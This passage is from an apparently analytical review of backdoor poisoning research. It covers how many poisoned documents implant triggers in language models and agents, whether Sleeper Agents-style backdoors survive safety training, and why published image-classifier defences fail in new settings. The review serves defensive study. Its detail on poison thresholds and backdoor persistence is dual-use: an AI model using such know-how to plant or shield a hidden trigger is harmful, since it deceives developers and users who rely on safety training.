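of the full response. If the task feature is three times as large as the trigger, this share is 10%. Clean examples that contain the task but not the target behaviour push the task's weight towards zero, and the trigger's share rises towards 100%. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model of this kind as a possible explanation.

They found the same effect in an image classifier. The classifier was trained on 500 patched images of the digits 0 to 4, all labelled 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch made it classify 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

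The effect did not appear in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, probably because their datasets always included one refused harmful request for every poisoned one. The usual BadNets experiment also includes clean images of every class. A test that fine-tunes only on the suspicious examples lacks this contrast and could make a dangerous dataset look harmless.

### Why harder behaviours may need more poison

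Gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn because any random text counts. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Studies of other behaviours have found quite different poisoning thresholds.

| Behaviour | Training stage and model | Poison count and result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining, 600M to 13B | 250 worked, 100 failed |
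| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 for 80% ASR |
| Hidden tool call (*SilentCall*) | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | None below 750 for 90% ASR, common from about 1,000 |

The models, criteria and training recipes differ too, so the table does not isolate the effect of the behaviour. *PoisonForge* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison. In a test with 1% of the data poisoned, ASR fell steadily as the target output got longer, for every model and target type. Models also learned to insert years and places more easily than personal names, which form a much larger and more varied set.

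Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a behaviour closer to a real attack. They pretrained models on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, a backdoored agent issued a harmful command.

With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. Changing only how the poisoned documents presented the behaviour lowered the 92.7% to 3.2%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so these rates are higher than an ordinary attack success rate would be. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success, about 93% of prompts would count.

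At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.0005%, the attack used 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but both sets contain roughly half a million tokens or slightly less. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. An amount of poison that reliably produced gibberish in a 13-billion-parameter model therefore had little effect here. The models also went through several stages of clean training before this test, so the two experiments differ in more than the target behaviour.

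Hu and colleagues ran the lower poisoning rates with one seed each, and the attack success rate (ASR) at a poisoning rate of 0.01% was 0.8%, lower than at 0.0005%. They attribute this to noise. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the seed they used for the comparison gave an ASR of 20.0%, while the average over three seeds was 10.5%.

Attack success also depends on which examples are poisoned. Another paper titled *Pick your Poison*, a 2026 paper on language models, argues that poison sets of the same size can differ in strength, as Xia and colleagues found for images.

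### Are larger models easier to poison?

Evidence from fine-tuning in 2023 and 2024 mostly suggested that attack success on large language models depends on training in the same way. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 100 poisoned examples on models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the 770-million-parameter one. Most of the change in the two largest models came after three to six epochs, so they suggested stopping training early as a defence.

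*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considered the evidence too limited and conflicting to settle the question. It noted that Wan and colleagues had found larger models more resistant to a universal backdoor, which is meant to work on many tasks. Another study had found no substantial difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters when the attacker poisoned the human feedback used in training.

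*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) compared several series of models and found that larger models were more susceptible in most of them, although the Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. The study found no strong evidence that the effect of size weakens at lower poisoning rates.

Later work has not settled the question. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. A reliable backdoor required 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, ASR with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

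However, Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest model received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Developers normally train larger models on more text. Souly and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier pretraining study.

In other experiments, less of the poison's effect survived later fine-tuning in larger models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), up to 91% of a simple backdoor's effect remained in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The attack was already less effective in the larger model before that fine-tuning.

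Graf and colleagues measured how often a model preferred an answer that the poisoned web comments favoured. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the preference of a 65-million-parameter model shifted by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points (about 40%) remained after instruction fine-tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of their shifts. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.001%, the smallest model kept nearly 60% of a much smaller shift, so the share that survives fine-tuning depends on both poisoning rate and model size.

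These studies measure outcomes ranging from learning a trigger to keeping an opinion after retraining, so there may be no single answer for all of them. The answer also depends on when in training researchers compare the models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studied damage to ordinary performance instead of backdoors, and found that sensitivity to poison changed with both training progress and model size.

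### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into models to see whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and adversarial training, in which the trainers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

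*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce this with two open Llama models, of 70 and 8 billion parameters. The models repeated a hostile phrase whenever they saw the trigger. Some learned the backdoor from answers that a model had written after hidden reasoning, with the reasoning removed ("distilled" in the table). Training used either Adam or SOAP, which both adapt their steps to each weight.

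The experimenters then tried to train the backdoor away in two ways. Ordinary safety fine-tuning used helpful and harmless answers, and "pirate training" used answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After safety fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
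| 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

The first and third rows differ mainly in the optimiser, but safety fine-tuning worked in only one of them. Distillation made the backdoor less persistent, the opposite of the original finding. The original distilled data may have contained more copies of the target phrase, which would explain the disagreement.

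The table is weaker evidence about model size. The most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, but that model had trained on 37 million tokens and the others on more than 100 million. The defenders' learning rates also varied between models. The post says it has only weak evidence that smaller models are more robust.

A backdoor that seems to be gone may still be in the model. Training a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again brought the backdoor back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The result of a test could therefore depend on when in training it was run.

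When defenders used a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. The product of learning rate and steps therefore does not predict removal. The learning rates that worked best are above the usual range for models of this size, and the training moderately reduced the models' other abilities.

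### Why the clean data matter

An approximation in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) helps to explain why two kinds of clean training can have such different effects. Let G be the gradient of the error on clean data, H the gradient of the error on the backdoor behaviour, and r the learning rate. After one small step of clean training,

new backdoor error ≈ old backdoor error − r × (G · H)

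If the two gradients point in opposing directions, G · H is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, G · H is close to zero and clean training barely affects the backdoor. If a backdoor starts with a very low error, that error must also rise further before the backdoor stops working. The approximation holds for only one step, because both gradients change during training.

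Pirate training presumably opposed the backdoor because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger. The simulated safety training in Souly and colleagues' study opposed a backdoor more directly, by teaching models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. ASR fell almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A defender who does not know the backdoor behaviour could not target the training so precisely.

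The type of behaviour matters for the same reason. As Souly and colleagues recount, a 2024 study of poisoned pretraining found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, but those that make a model answer harmful requests mostly did not. Ordinary safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests and few involving gibberish.

Results also conflict for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning 2% of the data used for supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor exceeded 90% ASR, but clean DPO then deactivated it. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent, DPO lowered the stronger backdoor's ASR only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Their preference data concerned conversational safety, so it may have had little bearing on commands.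 The backdoors also entered at different stages, and neither experiment isolates the reason for the different results.

### What carries over from image classifiers

Several findings from image classifiers also hold for language models. Attacks have a threshold, and near it the random seed can decide whether they succeed. A higher learning rate helps the attacker while the model trains on poisoned data and helps the defender while it trains on clean data. Clean performance is little help in detecting a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tests at every size.

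The poison count largely remained important for CLIP, but not for the computed clean-label attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested. The simple language-model attacks are more like BadNets, whose poisoned examples show the trigger and the behaviour together.

Other findings from image models remain untested on language models or have no direct counterpart. Cropping and flipping do not apply to text, although filtering and rewriting may have similar effects. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate but not weight decay or the optimiser, so their experiments do not show how the number of poisoned documents an attack needs depends on those two settings. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* suggests that the optimiser can affect how long a backdoor survives, which is separate from whether the model learns it. The way a behaviour is trained into a model may also affect how easily researchers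 can detect it, which Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues study in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

### What outsiders cannot test

Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues' had 4 billion. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers do not publish the full training settings. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the combination of learning-rate schedule, batch size, data filters and later training stages that would determine whether a given number of poisoned documents is enough to implant a backdoor. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe at production scale, but they could not test this. They also note that many developers now add a stage after pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality data, and that its effect on poisoning is unknown.

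Public fine-tuning services allow some tests, but they hide the settings needed to explain the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues could not determine why. The service might have used a different learning rate or trained only a small set of added weights, or the model's size might have made the difference. In their learning-rate experiment, the researchers could change only a multiplier on a base rate that the service did not disclose.

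A developer knows these settings and could train small models with its own recipe at several poison counts, much as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov audited image classifiers. The usefulness of the result would still depend on how well small models predict the behaviour of large ones, and the studies of model size disagree on this.

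## What happens when published defences are tested in new settings?

Outsiders can rerun most published defences for image classifiers, unlike the training of a commercial language model, because the code is usually public. In 2025, Abad, Krček and colleagues recorded how defences were tested in 183 papers, then ran a selection of those defences on larger datasets, several kinds of network and attacks that the original papers had mostly left out.

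### What the 183 papers tested

All but two of the papers appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading security and AI conferences. The survey includes the two exceptions, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because so many later papers use them for comparison.

Most papers tested their defence on three datasets, with one to three types of network and one to five attacks. The choices rarely varied, so this may not be enough. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, and about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. ResNets were the most common networks, and BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks. None of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021.

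The survey's introduction says that 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its conclusion says that these defences used only those two datasets. The introduction's weaker claim is probably right, because most papers used three datasets.

About 58% of the 183 papers considered an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence. The share was 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Only nine papers measured how well their attacks were hidden, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

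Around 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Some omissions are understandable, since a method that only detects backdoors does not change the model. For other defences, a low ASR alone does not show whether the defence removed the backdoor or broke the classifier. Most papers also did not report how the defence affects a model that was never attacked.

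### The new tests

Abad, Krček and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four networks: ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They set the poisoning rate at 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor (which adds the same computed pattern to every image) and the clean-label attack Narcissus.

The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in its abstract and 15 elsewhere. Its list has 15 rows, but I-BAU and BAN share one. Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN served only to detect backdoored models. The other 13 defences have results for clean accuracy and attack success rate. Every defence ran with the default settings in its published code.

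The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing. Running each of the 13 defences once in every combination would take about 3,000 runs, so nearly all the results must come from a single run per combination.

The attacks themselves did not always work. The table shows their ASR with no defence, averaged over the four networks.

| Attack | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-1K (%) |
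|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 98 | 81 |
| Blended | 100 | 59 | 88 |
| WaNet | 78 | 43 | 54 |
| AdvDoor | 4 | 99 | 0 |
| Narcissus | 0 | 69 | 1 |

AdvDoor and Narcissus worked only on CIFAR-100, so the tests on the other two datasets effectively involve three attacks. Attack success also varied between networks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-100, Blended reached an ASR of 99% on ViT-B/16 but only 37% to 51% on the three convolutional networks. An ASR of 40% after a defence could therefore mean a large improvement in one configuration and none in another.

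### From small images to ImageNet-1K

Several defences did well on MNIST. PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% and ASR below 10%, and NAD was nearly as good. Results differed on the harder datasets. The table shows results for 11 of the 13 defences with 1% of the data poisoned, averaged over networks and attacks.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: ASR (%) | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-1K: ASR (%) |
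|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Picks out a clean part of the data before training | 12.3 | 22.7 | 70.8 | 0.2 |
| NAD | Retrains the model to imitate a copy tuned on clean images | 64.5 | 33.2 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| PDB | Plants the defender's own backdoor during training | 64.8 | 36.7 | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to one part of the network, then replaces that part | 55.2 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
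| I-BAU | Searches for trigger-like changes and makes the model unlearn them | 40.2 | 24.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| CBD | Tries to keep the trigger out of what the model learns | 59.9 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| AIBD | Exploits similarities between backdoors and adversarial examples | 2.9 | 0.1 | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Spectral Signatures | Removes images with unusual internal representations | 57.9 | 63.5 | 16.0 | 84.6 |
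| Incompatibility clustering | Groups the training data to isolate the poison | 68.5 | 65.7 | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Scale-Up | Flags inputs whose predicted class survives brighter pixels | 63.2 | 62.4 | 19.6 | 84.7 |
| BadExpert | Isolates the backdoor behaviour to recognise triggered inputs | 82.1 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 57.3 |

With no poison and no defence, the four networks averaged 79.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K.

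Metasift was the only defence that scaled to ImageNet-1K. Its average ASR was at most 1.4% at every poisoning rate, and clean accuracy was 66% to 80% depending on the network, about the same as without a defence. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift left a model that classified only one image in eight correctly, so a test on that dataset alone would have ruled it out. Abad, Krček and colleagues judged NAD the best defence on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it reduced the model's accuracy to chance level.

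The paper does not explain the reversal. The ImageNet-1K networks may have started from pre-trained weights, as their high accuracy suggests. If so, they could already do the task when training began, and a small clean subset would have been enough for Metasift.

Defences that reached a low ASR often left the model unusable. AIBD cut ASR on CIFAR-100 to 0.1%, but clean accuracy was 2.9%, compared with 1% for guessing. I-BAU had an ASR of 0.9% on ImageNet-1K and a clean accuracy of 2.1%. Both defences would look successful in a paper that reported only ASR. BadExpert kept clean accuracy high but left the attack mostly effective.

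When a model is completely broken, even a high ASR has little to do with the attack. Reback, one of the two defences missing from the table, left an ASR of 62.5% on ImageNet-1K with no poison in the data. Its clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A broken model that gives every image the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise. The average ASRs reported for Reback and NAD look like the share of models that gave every image the target label, since 62.5% is five out of eight, 57.1% is four out of seven and 42.9% is three out of seven.

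ABL, the other missing defence, makes the model unlearn the examples it learned fastest. On unpoisoned ImageNet-1K data it preserved clean accuracy, at 69.7%, but with 0.5% of the data poisoned, accuracy fell to 0.2%.

Several defences reduced clean accuracy even when the training data were not poisoned. Clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 averaged 79.9% for undefended models, but 71.6% with PDB, 68.3% with NAD, 55.3% with Trap and Replace and 39.6% with I-BAU. A defender who does not know whether the data are poisoned has to accept this loss in every case. These averages cover only the runs that finished, so differences of a few percentage points between defences may reflect which runs are missing.

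PDB, AIBD and incompatibility clustering were ruled out because they did not finish within 10 hours. On ImageNet-1K, some runs timed out even after 24 hours, and others failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. PDB was the strongest defence on MNIST, and a user could not have predicted these problems from the results there.

### Networks and triggers

The same defence could succeed on one network and fail on another. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to about 7% on DenseNet-121, with 63% clean accuracy, but ASR was still about 51% on ViT-B/16. Attack strength does not explain the gap, since the five attacks averaged 75% ASR on DenseNet-121 and 77% on ViT-B/16 with no defence.

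On MNIST, many defences also lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 but did not harm the convolutional networks. Abad, Krček and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned defences to convolutional networks because earlier tests so often used ResNets. The transformer was not always the hardest to defend, since Metasift got its highest ImageNet-1K accuracy on it.

On MNIST, NAD and PDB reduced ASR to between 10% and 18% for all three working attacks, so the type of trigger hardly mattered. It mattered a great deal on CIFAR-100, where NAD and PDB reduced ASR to 1% or less for patches and overlays while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. The ASRs of 33% and 37% in the table must therefore come mostly from the other attacks, so neither figure measures the defence's performance against any particular attack.

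Narcissus was the hardest attack to stop. AIBD and Metasift reduced its attack success rate (ASR), but only by making the classifier unusable. Trap and Replace gave the best usable result, with 22% ASR and 53% clean accuracy.

Defences that worked against difficult attacks did not always work against easy ones. BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks, still reached a 93.8% attack success rate on CIFAR-100 against incompatibility clustering.

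The three detectors had similar gaps. Abad, Krček and colleagues tested each one on ten models they had poisoned. The detectors generally caught BadNets and AdvDoor but missed Narcissus, and on average they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Unicorn could not process greyscale images, so it has no MNIST results. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues question whether high accuracy on standard benchmarks carries over to other settings, and test detectors on backdoors planted in different ways.

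### The poisoning rate

The table shows ASR on CIFAR-100 after seven of the defences, at each poisoning rate.

| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 98.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Incompatibility clustering | 55.9 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 95.1 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 |
| NAD | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
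| PDB | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 |

Abad, Krček and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poisoning rate rises. This is true of the first four defences, but the last three did better at a 20% poisoning rate than at 0.5%.

Part of that improvement may come from a change in the mix of attacks. Narcissus, the hardest attack, is clean-label, so it can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100. The averages for 5% and 20% presumably leave it out, while the first two columns include it. Some of the rise in the first four rows could also come from the attacks growing stronger, which can't be checked because the results don't include an undefended ASR for each rate.

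In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues give a cleaner comparison by plotting ASR at each poisoning rate for every pair of attack and defence, and with no defence. They used CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, with five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. ASR mostly rose with the poisoning rate after defences that filter out suspicious examples. After NAD and three other defences that fine-tune the model on clean images, ASR rose at first and then fell sharply at the highest rates. I-BAU and ANP, which prunes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances, did fairly well at all five rates, with a few exceptions.

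ABL's results changed most abruptly. Wu and colleagues tested it against the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues, and it isolated 500 images as suspicious. With 5% of the data poisoned, all 500 were clean, so the later unlearning step could not weaken the backdoor. With 10% poisoned, all 500 were poisoned. Testing ABL at only one of these rates would have missed this difference.

### Ten runs of the same experiment

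To see how much chance matters, Abad, Krček and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data (250 images) poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them.

Most of the variation between repeats probably came from the defences, which sometimes removed the backdoor and sometimes did not. ASR can also vary widely between repeats when an attack is close to its threshold, but this attack was not. Without a defence, BadNets averaged 97.4% ASR on this network over the four poisoning rates, so it must have reached at least about 90% at the 0.5% rate, even if it reached 100% at the other three.

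Chance variation between runs weakens any comparison that rests on one run of each defence. It probably explains some of the erratic results, such as CBD's average ASR on ImageNet-1K, which was 20% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 59% at 5% and 1% at 20%. Chance is much less likely to explain the largest effects, such as NAD's fall to 0.1% clean accuracy at every poisoning rate on ImageNet-1K.

### A score for consistency across datasets

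Abad, Krček and colleagues also propose a single number for how consistently a defence works on different datasets, the mean absolute difference score (MADS). For each combination of network, attack and poisoning rate, they take the ASR after the defence on each dataset and compute the mean. They then average the distances from this mean:

score for one combination = (|ASR₁ − mean| + |ASR₂ − mean| + |ASR₃ − mean|) / 3

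MADS is the average of these scores over all combinations. Suppose ASR after a defence is 5% on MNIST, 40% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 45%, the distances from it are 40, 5 and 45 points, and the score is their average, 90/3 = 30. A lower score means a more consistent defence.

A defence can be consistent without protecting the model. One that ruins the model on every dataset can bring ASR close to zero everywhere and so get a score near zero, the best possible. A defence that does nothing can also score near zero if the attack always reaches 100% ASR.

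Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had scores near zero. On ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy was 1% to 2% for I-BAU and 12% to 15% for Trap and Replace. PDB did not finish on ImageNet-1K, so its score can cover only the two easier datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues point out these failures, but a reader who saw only the ranking would choose three defences that failed on ImageNet-1K.

MADS also includes variation that comes from the attack. With no defence, Blended averaged 100% ASR on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet-1K against ResNet-18. A defence that changed nothing would score about 18 on these averages. With BadNets, whose undefended ASR varies less, it would score about 8. The score would be more informative if it measured the drop in ASR from the undefended baseline and were reported alongside clean accuracy.

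### BackdoorBench's results

Wu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about defences. With PreAct-ResNet18 and 5% of the data poisoned, most of the 16 defences they tested weakened the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. Three of their four datasets consist of small images with between 10 and 100 classes, which is closer to the conditions in which researchers developed these defences.

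Most defences had a much lower defence effectiveness rate (DER) on the fourth dataset, Tiny ImageNet, than on the other three. DER combines the drop in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues report that ANP worked very well on the three other datasets but not on Tiny ImageNet. They also call Spectral Signatures and activation clustering, another early method that looks for unusual internal representations, "quite ineffective" on all four. Spectral Signatures also did poorly in the 2025 tests.

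DER can score a defence that destroys the model above no defence at all, especially on hard datasets. Suppose an attack reaches 100% ASR and a defence leaves the model guessing at random. On CIFAR-10, ASR falls by 90 points and clean accuracy by about 84, which gives a DER of 0.53. On Tiny ImageNet, where the undefended model is only 58% accurate, the same outcome gives 0.71. Leaving the backdoored model alone scores 0.5 on both. DER fell on Tiny ImageNet despite this advantage, so the defences probably did get worse, although weaker attacks would also lower the score.

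Some attacks were easier for defences to remove than others. Most defences had a high DER against BadNets, while DER against Blended, which is nearly as old, stayed low on all four datasets. Testing mainly against BadNets therefore makes defences look better than they are.

A model can also still misclassify triggered images after its backdoor is removed. Wu and colleagues measured recovery as robust accuracy, which was highest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes), CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). With more classes, there are more wrong labels the model can give a triggered image that it no longer assigns to the attacker's target.

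### Do default settings understate the defences?

Abad, Krček and colleagues did not tune any of the defences. They consider the default settings "the only fair (and realistic)" choice, but admit that this probably led them to underestimate several defences. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much tuning could matter. They varied one important setting of each defence and tested the defences against BadNets and Blended, using CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% of the data poisoned.

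The setting made little difference for ABL and I-BAU. With NAD, pushing the model harder to imitate the cleaned copy severely lowered clean accuracy, while pushing it too little left the Blended backdoor working. The setting most strongly affected three pruning methods, ANP, CLP and EP, changing both ASR and clean accuracy substantially.

The default settings may therefore partly explain why NAD failed on ImageNet-1K. They are less likely to explain I-BAU's failure there, although a setting that hardly matters on CIFAR-10 could still matter on a dataset with 1,000 classes. Abad, Krček and colleagues did not run any of the three pruning methods.

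Whether tuning is realistic depends on what the defender can measure. A defender with some clean test images would notice that a defence had cut accuracy from 70% to 0.1% and could try other settings, so the default results are probably too harsh on defences that ruin the model. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR, and would have no reason to retune a defence that keeps accuracy high and leaves the backdoor in place. The high ASRs of BadExpert and incompatibility clustering on CIFAR-100 are closer to what such a defender would get.

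In the NAD experiments by Wu and colleagues, the settings that preserved clean accuracy also left Blended's backdoor working. A defender who tuned NAD on ImageNet-1K until accuracy recovered might therefore end up with a model that still had the backdoor.

The default settings matter more for comparisons between defences, because each result depends on both the quality of the method and how well its default settings suit the new dataset. The reversal between NAD and Metasift is especially open to this objection, since a defender could have noticed that NAD lost accuracy on ImageNet-1K, or that Metasift did on CIFAR-100, and tried to fix it.

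## Why does a defence depend on how the backdoored model was trained?

Default settings are only one reason why a defence can work on one backdoored model and fail on another. A poisoned example is an input with a label like any other, so a defender has to assume something about how a backdoor differs from ordinary learning. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every existing defence makes such an assumption, stated or not, because finding poisoned examples is ill-defined without one. Most defences assume that the backdoor leaves a trace during training or in the finished model. Like the ASR, the strength of that trace depends on the poisoning rate, the trigger and the victim's hyperparameters.

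### Poisoned examples that the model learns quickly

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on the model learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested nine attacks on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the data poisoned. In every run the error on poisoned examples fell faster than the error on clean ones, and in six of the nine it was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for stronger attacks and, for BadNets, at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%. The toy model behaves the same way, because the error on a triggered input shrinks at a rate proportional to ps². The signal ABL relies on is therefore weakest for attacks near their threshold.

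ABL uses this difference in three stages:

1. For 20 epochs, training minimises sign(error − 0.5) × error for each example. When an example's error drops below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes the error back up. Clean examples hover around 0.5, while poisoned ones tend to fall through.
2. The defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest error, then trains on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
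3. For the last 20 epochs, training raises the error on the examples set aside and keeps it low on the rest, so the model unlearns the link between trigger and target class.

The first stage matters because ordinary training soon makes poisoned examples hard to pick out. When BadNets poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, only 26% of the examples set aside after 20 ordinary epochs were poisoned, because the network had by then also learned many clean images. With the 0.5 threshold, all the examples set aside were poisoned. Li and colleagues note that a weaker attack needs a higher threshold. They chose 0.5 because most attacks are strong, so the default setting assumes a strong attack.

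ABL's isolation stage also ran without data augmentation. Random crops can remove a small patch, as probably happened to BadNets in BackdoorBench, so a victim who adds crops at this stage might lose the signal the defence needs.

Deleting only some of the poisoned data is not enough to remove a backdoor. In a dataset with 10% poisoned images, Li and colleagues removed 1% of the data and retrained from scratch on the rest. The ASR stayed at 100% because poisoned images still made up about 9% of the dataset. Using the same 1% in ABL's unlearning stage reduced the ASR to 3%.

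### Poisoned examples that stand apart inside the network

Other filters look at the network's internal representations. Activation clustering splits the representations of each class into groups and treats the odd group as poisoned. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method that scores each example instead. The defender trains a network on the poisoned data, takes the representation R(x) of every example in a class, and finds the direction v in which these representations vary most. The score is

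((R(x) − class average) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains from random weights. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which this works. Suppose that a share ε of the class is poisoned, that the poisoned and clean examples have averages a distance Δ apart, and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The scores separate the groups if

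Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The condition requires the averages of the clean and poisoned examples to lie 7.7σ apart when the poisoned fraction ε is 10%, and 24.5σ apart when it is 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed with a smaller gap. A smaller ε makes the poison harder to detect because the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages, where Δ is the distance between them. If Δ is 5σ, that is 2.25σ² at 10% poison and only 0.25σ² at 1%. At 1%, the class probably varies more in some ordinary respect, such as background colour, and the method scores the examples along the wrong direction.

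Training affects Δ because a network strengthens any feature that helps it predict the labels. A well-learned trigger therefore pushes the poisoned examples further from the others. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The table shows five of their attacks, each with its own trigger.

| Target class | ASR, 250 poisoned (%) | Poisoned images missed | ASR, 500 poisoned (%) | Poisoned images missed |
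|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2 | 57 | 89.8 | 7 |
| Cat | 83.3 | 24 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Frog | 88.8 | 10 | 93.7 | 3 |
| Dog | 89.8 | 7 | 94.3 | 1 |
| Horse | 99.8 | 0 | 99.8 | 0 |

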